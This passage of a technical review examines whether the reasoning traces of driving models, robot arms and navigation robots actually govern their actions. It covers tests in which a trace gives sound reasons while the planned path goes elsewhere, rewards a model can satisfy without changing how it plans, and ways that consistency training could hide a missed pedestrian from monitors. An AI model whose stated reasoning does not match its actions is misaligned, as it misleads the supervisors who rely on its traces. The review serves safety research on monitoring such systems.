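GRPO did not improve the model that had already learned from traces. It greatly improved the untrained model when the input included text about the car. Without this text, GRPO made the untrained model's open-loop score and collision rate much worse but raised its closed-loop score by 18 points. Song and colleagues report that this version fell well below the untrained model, but that is true only of the first two measures.

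They conclude that reinforcement learning can't restore the link between reasoning and planning. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that these rewards didn't restore it, because none of them required the model to use its reasoning. A model can earn the position and velocity rewards by extrapolating its past path, and the format reward checks only the layout.

In another experiment, they added a reward for mentioning the traffic lights, signs and road users that matter to the decision. The models learned to mention more than 70 per cent of them on average, but their paths still depended heavily on the text about the car. A model can earn this reward by improving its description without changing how it plans.

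### Altering an input that the trace should account for

Song and colleagues also designed a test that requires no further training. They add a small false sideways velocity to the text about the car and measure how far the end of the predicted path moves. If the car's speed is $v$, the added velocity is $\delta v$, and a path that simply followed it for $T$ seconds would end $\delta v T$ metres to the side. They divide the actual movement by this distance:

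$$\mathrm{RID} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lVert \mathbf{p}_i - \tilde{\mathbf{p}}_i \rVert}{\delta\, v_i\, T}$$

Here $\mathbf{p}_i$ is the end of the original path in scenario $i$ and $\tilde{\mathbf{p}}_i$ is the end of the new one. A value of 0 means the false velocity had no effect, and 1 means the path moved as far as the false velocity would carry the car. The test covered 300 scenarios and used the model trained on traces and then with GRPO.

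| Added sideways velocity, as a share of speed | Average movement of the path's end | RID |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.55 m | 1.00 |
| 6% | 2.17 m | 1.47 |
| 8% | 3.75 m | 2.04 |
| 10% | 5.89 m | 2.17 |
| 30% | 15.46 m | 2.04 |

For a car travelling at 10 metres per second, a 10 per cent change adds 1 metre per second, which would carry it 3 metres sideways in three seconds. At a ratio of 2.17, the end of the path moves about 6.5 metres, more than the width of a lane.

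Song and colleagues expect a sound policy to correct the false velocity with its images. That expectation is only partly fair, because images from a single moment show which way the road runs but not how fast the car is moving. A value near 1 could mean the model relies on its speed sensor. Moving twice as far as the false velocity implies is harder to justify. GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024 with no driving training, also overreacted, with a value of 1.35 for a 10 per cent change.

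This measure shows reliance on the text about the car, but a policy could rely on both that text and its trace. To address this, Song and colleagues ran a second version of the test in which they mirrored the sideways part of the car's history, so that a recent drift to the left became a drift to the right, and kept the images and the current state the same. The planned manoeuvre changed direction, but the trace did not. In every output they inspected, the model gave correct reasons for one direction, such as a left turn, and planned a path in the other. They don't say how many outputs they inspected.

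For a supervisor, a sound trace paired with an unsafe plan is a more serious failure than a wrong trace. In another example, the car was waiting at a red light with pedestrians nearby. After a false sideways velocity was added, the trace still gave good reasons to stay stopped, but the model planned a swerve, so someone reading the trace would have had no warning.

### Why the two driving studies can both be right

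Lin and colleagues call the reasoning trace an active controller of the decision, while Song and colleagues call it a by-product. Both studies replaced text at run time, so the method alone doesn't explain the disagreement. The models in the two studies differ in both their inputs and their outputs.

| | Li Auto, direction | Li Auto, path | DriveMind, path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | A short phrase | Five points | Positions and velocities over three seconds |
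| Does the trace usually contain the answer in words? | Yes | Only roughly | Only roughly |
| Easiest source of the answer | The end of the trace | Probably the image | The car's recent movement |
| Effect of wrong text | F1 falls by 84% | Error rises by 9% | Score falls by 0.2% |

The direction task and the path task at Li Auto used the same kind of model, and the researchers replaced the whole trace in both. The effect was large only in the direction task, where the trace already contained the answer. The words "turn right" in a trace are enough to produce the answer "turn right", but they don't determine the five exact points of a path.

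A policy probably learns to use whichever input predicts the action most easily. This explanation fits all three columns, although neither study tested it directly. If so, a low dependence score may reflect the other inputs more than the quality of the reasoning.

The form of the output therefore matters for robots that move among people. A model trained on MUSON ends its reasoning with one of six phrases, much as in the Li Auto direction task, so its answer could depend strongly on the end of the trace and hardly at all on the reasons. A policy that predicts a path from recent positions has a shortcut like DriveMind's. Someone walking steadily along a pavement will usually keep doing so, and the robot's recent positions show this without any information about other people.

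### Robot arms that follow corrected text

Experiments with robot arms show that text can also change continuous movements. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, a 2.9-billion-parameter model that writes a new trace before each set of ten movements. All ten simulated tasks use the same scene, so the image alone doesn't determine whether the arm should turn on the stove or put a bowl on a plate.

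The experiment changed object names in the instruction, the trace or both. For example, "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". The success rate always measures completion of the original task, and each row covers 600 attempts.

| Instruction | Trace | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong object | 76.5% |
| Wrong object | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
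| Wrong object | Correct | 59.3% |

Restoring the correct trace recovered 47.8 points of the lost success (95 per cent confidence interval 31.7 to 63.8). Success rose in all ten tasks, by 10 to 87 points. The images and the wrong instruction were the same with both traces, so the correct trace caused the gain. Trinh and colleagues specified this comparison before running the last condition, which makes it more convincing than a pattern found afterwards.

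They had predicted that success would recover to 5 to 15 points below the normal rate, but it only recovered to 38 points below. The wrong instruction probably still affected the movements, or the conflict between the two texts may have caused errors. They also inserted the trace slightly differently from normal use and did not measure how that affected success. Testing an empty trace would help separate the benefit of correct text from the benefit of removing wrong text.

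Wrong traces lowered success most in tasks where only language specifies the goal. In an earlier run across four groups of tasks, success fell by 19.3 points in this group and by 3.2 to 6.2 points in the other three, where the scene determines more of the task. This fits the explanation suggested for the driving models. A navigation policy already has its goal as coordinates and can see the obstacles, so wrong text might have little effect on an open pavement. It could have more effect where the right action depends on a rule that the policy hasn't learned to connect with the image.

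Zawalski and colleagues found a similar effect when people corrected a real robot arm. A person described the mistake in ordinary language, ChatGPT rewrote the trace accordingly, and the arm used the new trace for five steps. On the hardest tasks, these corrections raised the arm's success rate from 32 to 80 per cent. Part of the gain came from the person's knowledge, but that knowledge could only help because the arm's movements depended on the trace.

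Neither experiment shows that the arm's own reasons are faithful. Trinh and colleagues replaced the name of an object everywhere in the trace, including the final command, so the arm may have used only the name and the command. In the five attempts they watched with a wrong trace, the arm failed in the two where the named object was in the scene and succeeded in the three where it was not. Five attempts are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a wrong trace is most harmful when it describes something the robot can do.

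### The missing test for robots among people

None of the social navigation studies described so far changes the stated reason while keeping the conclusion the same. Munje and colleagues came closest by varying the scene description in the prompt. But those descriptions included how the robot should respond to each person, so the models could have relied on the recommended response without using the facts behind it.

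The missing test needs a policy that writes its reasoning before choosing from a fixed list of actions. Suppose a robot comes to a narrow gap beside roadworks as a woman with a pushchair approaches from the other side. The robot writes, "A woman with a pushchair is coming through the gap. People go first in narrow gaps. Decision: Stay Still." An engineer then edits this text, one change at a time, before the policy chooses its action.

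| Change | New text | If the policy copies the conclusion | If the policy uses the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | "The woman has turned round and left the gap." | Stay Still | Go Straight becomes more likely |
| Norm | "Whoever is closer to a gap goes first, and I am closer." | Stay Still | Go Straight becomes more likely |
| Conclusion | "Decision: Go Straight" | Go Straight | Stay Still remains fairly likely |
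| Wording only | "A lady with a pram is coming through the gap." | Stay Still | Stay Still |

The change of wording, which keeps the meaning the same, is a control, because any edit can slightly change a language model's output. Edits to the pedestrian or the norm must have a clearly larger effect than this control to count as evidence that the reasoning changes the action.

The engineer should record probabilities as well as the chosen action. If $c$ is the original trace and $c'$ the edited one, the effect is

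$$\Delta = \log\frac{p(\text{Stay Still} \mid o, c)}{p(\text{Go Straight} \mid o, c)} - \log\frac{p(\text{Stay Still} \mid o, c')}{p(\text{Go Straight} \mid o, c')}$$

Suppose the edit lowers the probability of Stay Still from 0.98 to 0.90 and raises that of Go Straight from 0.02 to 0.10. The robot still waits, but $\Delta$ is about 1.7, so the stated reason had an effect. For a policy that produces a path, the engineer would measure how far the edit moves the path.

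A trace whose reasons contradict its conclusion is unlike the training data, which may lead the policy to follow the conclusion instead of the reasons. The engineer should therefore repeat the test with the conclusion removed from both versions, so that they differ only in how they describe the pedestrian or the norm and the policy has no stated decision to copy.

The image still shows the woman in all these cases. If the robot keeps waiting after the text has been changed, it may be ignoring its reasons, or it may be relying on a correct image. To separate these, the engineer also needs a version of the image without her. Here are invented probabilities of Stay Still for three policies, with the conclusion removed from the text:

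| Policy | Woman in image and text | Woman only in image | Woman only in text | Woman in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.08 |

Policy A relies on the image and hardly uses the text. Its trace can still be faithful if it mentions the woman when she is there and leaves her out when she isn't. Policy B relies on the text, so a person could correct it by editing the trace, but one false sentence could send it towards the woman. Policy C waits if she appears in either the image or the text. It is the safest of the three in this scene, although it will sometimes wait when nobody is there.

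Making a robot's actions depend strongly on its written reasoning is therefore not a safety goal in itself. A sentence about a person the camera missed should be able to stop the robot, but a false statement that the way is clear should not make it move.

The norm is harder to test in this way because it isn't visible in the image. The engineer could use pairs of scenes that differ in one relevant fact, such as whether the pedestrian signal on an empty road is red or green. If the trace mentions the signal but the robot moves the same way on red and green, the signal did not affect the action. If the robot stops only on red, the engineer can edit the trace to find out whether the signal affects the action through the trace or directly through the image.

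MUSON would be a practical place to start, because a program could edit one field of its reasoning without changing the others. The test would need a few hundred scenes, including many where the right action is to stop or turn. If an edit changed the action in none of 200 scenes, it would probably change the action in fewer than 1.5 per cent of similar scenes. Each edit requires only one more prediction from the policy and no contact with the public, so the test takes far less work than counting collisions.

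## Making actions follow the stated reasoning

A robot's movements don't always match its written reasoning. Developers can check each proposed movement against the text while the robot runs, or train the policy so that the two match more often. Both approaches have had some success with robot arms and driving models, but they carry a risk for a robot among people, because the movement is sometimes right when the text is wrong.

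### Checking a movement before the robot makes it

Wu, Li and colleagues built a run-time check in *Do What You Say* for a simulated robot arm that does household tasks. The arm's policy writes a list of steps, notes which ones it has finished and names the next one, such as picking up the soup. The check then works as follows:

1. The policy proposes ten sequences of movements for that step.
2. Ten copies of the simulator play out the sequences and produce an image of each result.
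3. GPT-4o compares each result with the written step and answers yes or no.
4. The arm carries out the first sequence that gets a yes.

| Test | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| New combinations of familiar tasks | 38% | 53% |
| New background and camera angle | 25% | 45% |

The method needs no extra training, and it helps when the policy plans correctly but moves badly. It can't help much when all ten proposals are poor. On the instruction to put the milk and butter in a basket, success rose only from 0 to 4 per cent.

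These results depend on near-perfect predictions, because the arm's test world and the ten copies run on the same simulator. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings, and on a pavement that model would have to predict what people will do. The check is also slow. Wu and colleagues report an average of 347 milliseconds per step with ten proposals, but each GPT-4o query takes 7 to 10 seconds. During one query, a robot and a pedestrian closing at 2 metres per second would get 14 to 20 metres closer.

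In *Think Twice, Act Once*, Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026) test whether an action is right for the task rather than whether it matches the stated reasoning. At each step of a simulated household task, a three-billion-parameter VLM proposes 16 actions, each with its own reasoning trace. A second VLM of the same size judges each proposal five times, and the robot takes the action with the largest share of yes answers.

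The second model, the verifier, needs examples of mistakes, which recordings of successful runs don't contain. Singhi and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's o3 turn successful runs into failed ones and explain each error. In one example, the robot tries to pick up a tennis racket before finding it. The trained verifier raised success from 65 to 71 per cent on one benchmark and from 44 to 49 per cent on another. With an untrained verifier, success was 64 and 44 per cent, so choosing among many proposals didn't help without the training. Each step takes 96 model calls and about 8 seconds, compared with 3 seconds for a single action.

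A verifier that got no image did almost as well, with 71 and 47.5 per cent. Singhi and colleagues suggest that the traces already describe the scene well enough. But in navigation, a verifier that relies on the trace will miss any pedestrian the trace leaves out. Their verifier also rejects actions that don't advance the task. Waiting for a pedestrian doesn't bring a robot closer to its goal, so a navigation verifier would need many training examples in which waiting is correct.

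### Rewarding agreement during training

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is a driving model that writes a reasoning trace, then uses it as an input to compute a six-second path. After imitation training, its developers use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, the path and the agreement between them. A language model scores the reasoning from 0 to 5 by comparing the trace with a reference trace.

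This stage raised the reasoning score by 45 per cent and the agreement score by 37 per cent, both in relative terms. In closed-loop simulation, the complete system left the road 35 per cent less often and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters than a version that predicts only paths. These safety figures compare whole systems, so they don't show what the agreement reward contributed. The reward's advantage over a run-time check is speed, since reasoning and actions are compared only during training. The model takes 99 milliseconds per decision in a real car.

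Puthumanaillam and colleagues train a robot arm more directly to depend on its text. After ordinary training, the smaller of their two models moved much the same way even when the trace contradicted the right movement. They therefore replaced about 5 per cent of the training traces with contradictory ones and penalised the model for staying close to the demonstrated movement:

$$L_{\text{cf}} = \max(0,\ m - d)^2$$

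Here $d$ is the average difference between the predicted and demonstrated movements, and $m$ is the smallest difference that avoids a penalty. With $m = 0.5$ and $d = 0.2$, the penalty is 0.09. The larger model already responded to conflicting traces, and the penalty did not measurably improve it.

On real hardware, the smaller model's success rate rose by 82.2 percentage points, but this gain came from the whole method, including the new traces and a separate VLM that writes them while the arm works. In one demonstration, the VLM ran alongside the controller and updated the trace about once a second while the arm received 15 commands a second.

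The same penalty could be dangerous in navigation. Suppose the expert stopped for a child, and the contradictory trace contains an instruction to continue along an empty path. The penalty then pushes the policy away from stopping, although the child is in the image. A safer version would apply the penalty only to false traces that add a hazard. When a false trace leaves a hazard out, the expert's stop should remain the training target.

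### Checking every link in the trace

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues argue that agreement between the final decision and the path is not enough. Their driving model writes a scene description $z_1$, a justification $z_2$ and a decision $z_3$, such as "yield" with "lane keeping". It then outputs a path $a$ of 24 points over six seconds. Under their strictest definition, a faithful policy forms a chain in which each part depends only on the one before:

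$$p(a, z \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\; p(z_2 \mid z_1)\; p(z_3 \mid z_2)\; p(a \mid z_3)$$

If an engineer changes the decision from "lane keeping" to "turn right", the path must turn right, whatever the image $o$ shows. Testing this requires edits to the trace, which are impractical to build into training. Foutter and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition that needs only finished answers. They check five pairs of parts for contradictions. With $R_i = 1$ if pair $i$ is consistent and 0 if it isn't, the score for an answer is

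$$F = R_1 R_2 R_3 R_4 R_5$$

A single contradiction reduces the whole score to zero. If the judgements were perfect, every policy that meets the strict definition would pass, but so could a policy that writes a consistent trace while computing its path directly from the image.

The training procedure has four steps:

1. **Collect examples.** The team assembled 40,000 answers. They included the model's own answers, reference annotations, answers with one part swapped in from another scene, and answers into which Gemini had written a contradiction.
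2. **Label the links.** Gemini 3.1 Pro judged each pair. In a trial with 100 answers, it agreed with the majority of four people in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the link.
3. **Train a critic.** A four-billion-parameter VLM called Pinocchio learned to predict Gemini's judgements. Its balanced accuracy, which gives consistent and inconsistent pairs equal weight, was between 78 and 94 per cent.
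4. **Train the driving model.** GRPO compared 16 answers per scene, using the reward

$$r = -\text{path error} + \sum_{i=1}^{5} \log c_i + r_{\text{format}}$$

where $c_i$ is the critic's probability that link $i$ is consistent. A single value near zero lowers the reward sharply.

The definition compares the justification with the scene description, but Gemini's labelling instructions were to compare the justification with the camera image. Comparing it with the image is more useful for safety because the description may be wrong.

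The next table gives the results on about 20,000 German driving scenes. All three versions started from the same model. "Reference grading" means an untrained VLM scored each answer against a correct one, using *Alpamayo-R1*'s grading instructions.

| Consistent answers | Path reward only | Reference grading | Five-link reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and description | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Description and justification | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
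| Justification and decision | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Decision and path | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Justification and path | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| All five links | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |
| Average path error | 4.17 m | 4.28 m | 4.32 m |

The first column supports the argument against checking only the last step. The decision and the path agreed in 73.6 per cent of answers, but all five links held in only 43.4 per cent. So in about 30 per cent of answers, the decision and the path agreed but at least one other link failed. After training on all five links, this still happened in 21 per cent of answers.

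The five-link reward increased the path error by about 4 per cent compared with the path reward alone. It also needs 80 critic judgements for each training scene, but none while the car drives. Some of the gain may reflect Gemini's standards, because Gemini both provided the critic's labels and judged the final answers.

Foutter and colleagues also tried two rewards meant to make the model's path depend on its reasoning trace. The first favoured traces that made the model's own path more probable. With this reward, the share of answers with five consistent links fell from 27.7 per cent before reinforcement learning to 25.0 per cent after it. The second favoured paths that were more probable with the model's own trace than with a trace for a different manoeuvre. This raised the share to 43.9 per cent, almost the same as with the path reward alone. Rewarding a policy for depending on its text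 therefore doesn't ensure that the text makes sense.

### When the trace misses a pedestrian

A robot that faithfully follows a wrong trace is consistent but unsafe. Checking five links doesn't solve this problem, because Gemini is instructed to check whether the things mentioned in the scene description are visible, but not whether the description leaves out anything important.

Suppose a delivery robot is moving along a pavement at 1 metre per second, and a woman ahead is kneeling to tie her shoe. The robot writes, "A wide pavement runs past a row of shops. The robot can continue to the corner. Decision: Go Straight." The text is true but doesn't mention the woman. Given only the image, the policy would stop with 90 per cent probability.

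If the action comes from the image, the robot will probably stop, and its log will contain a misleading trace. If the action depends only on the written decision, the robot will drive into her. The second robot meets the strict definition of faithfulness and could pass all five checks.

A run-time check like the one in *Do What You Say* could make the first robot more dangerous. With ten independent proposals, the chance that at least one goes straight is

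$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

The verifier checks which proposed movements fulfil the plan to continue to the corner. If the check is correct, the verifier rejects the proposals to stop and accepts one that goes straight. The chance that the robot drives on then rises from 10 to 65 per cent.

The five-link reward can push training in the same direction. In the table's example, the expert stopped, and the critic gives 0.9 to a consistent link and 0.05 to a contradiction. A robot that drives on at 1 metre per second for six seconds has an average path error of about 3.1 metres. The table omits the format reward because it is the same for every answer.

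| Text | Movement | Path error | Sum of link scores | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the woman | Stops | 0 m | −6.3 | −6.3 |
| Omits the woman | Drives on | 3.1 m | −0.5 | −3.7 |
| Mentions the woman | Stops | 0 m | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The highest-scoring answer mentions the person and has the robot stop, so training favours it if the policy produces it at least occasionally. But if every answer in the group omits her, driving on earns more than stopping, and GRPO makes driving on more likely. Path error grows with speed, so with these numbers stopping earns more only once the robot moves faster than about 1.8 metres per second. A balance between the two parts of the reward that works for cars may therefore fail at walking pace. Developers could correct this by adding a large separate penalty for any path that comes too close to a person.

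Reference grading is better at catching this omission because it compares the robot's trace with a correct one that mentions the woman. It also produced the most accurate scene descriptions in the German scenes. However, it can penalise omissions only during training, because there is no reference trace when the robot meets someone new.

Foutter and colleagues took 66 driving scenes and had Gemini add a hazard, such as a fallen cyclist, to each image. Gemini then judged how the models' text and paths changed. In the model trained with the five-link reward, the text responded properly in 12 scenes and the path in 21. So in at least nine scenes, the path responded properly and the text didn't. Forcing the path to follow the text could have removed those reactions.

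The text and path both suited the hazard and agreed with each other in only five scenes, compared with three for Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model. Foutter and colleagues call this a 1.6-fold improvement, but a difference of two scenes could easily be due to chance. The images were artificial and nobody drove the paths, so the test provides little evidence about accident rates.

As in the roadworks example, the robot is safer if the text can stop it but never cancel a stop. Suppose the image-based action misses 4 of 100 people in the robot's way, and the text misses 10. A robot that obeys only the text misses 10, but if either can stop the robot, it misses at most 4, and fewer if the text catches some of those 4. The robot will also stop needlessly more often. If the image-based action causes 2 needless stops per 100 clear scenes and the text causes 3, the robot will stop needlessly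 in 3 to 5 of them.

### What a supervisor can learn from the text

The value of a trace to a supervisor depends on when the policy writes it and whether the action could have used it.

| Training arrangement | Text available when the robot moves | What the supervisor can learn | What the supervisor can't tell from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-only | None | Nothing beyond the movement itself | Any reason for the movement |
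| Reason-first | Yes | What the policy wrote before it chose | Whether the choice depended on it |
| Reason-first, with rewards for agreement | Yes | Which movement to expect | What the text omits, and whether the movement depended on it |
| Action-first | None until after the choice | An explanation that usually fits the action | Whether the stated reason produced the action |
| Auxiliary reasoning | None | How the model describes the scene if someone asks later | Why the policy moved as it did |

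An action-first explanation comes too late to stop the action it explains, but it might help prevent the next one. If a robot moves forward and then writes that the crossing is empty even though a cyclist is approaching, a monitoring program could stop it before it goes further. Auxiliary reasoning gives the program no trace to read at that moment, and a trace that an engineer requests afterwards did not influence the movement.

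Puthumanaillam and colleagues use a separate VLM to advise the controller, so the log contains the text that the controller received. A supervisor can use this text to find bad advice, but it isn't an explanation that the controller generated for its action.

Even when the reasoning trace comes before the action, a supervisor can rarely read it in time. A 100-word trace takes 25 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, during which a robot moving at 1 metre per second covers 25 metres. The "runtime safety cross-checks" that *Alpamayo-R1* envisions would therefore have to be automatic.

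One such check could compare the trace with the output of a separate person detector. If the detector finds someone within three metres and the trace mentions nobody, the robot slows down and marks the moment in its log. This would catch the kneeling woman whenever the detector finds her, and it works even if the trace is unfaithful. A second check could flag any moment when the trace favours continuing but the action is to stop. The robot should still stop, and an engineer can look at the image later.

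Rewarding a robot for matching its actions to its stated reasoning makes mismatches between the two less useful for detecting mistakes. Before such training, a robot that overlooks a person in its reasoning may still stop, and the mismatch reveals the mistake. Afterwards, the reasoning and the movement may both miss the person, and the log will look normal. Developers who use these rewards should therefore measure how often both miss a person, using scenes where people's positions are known.
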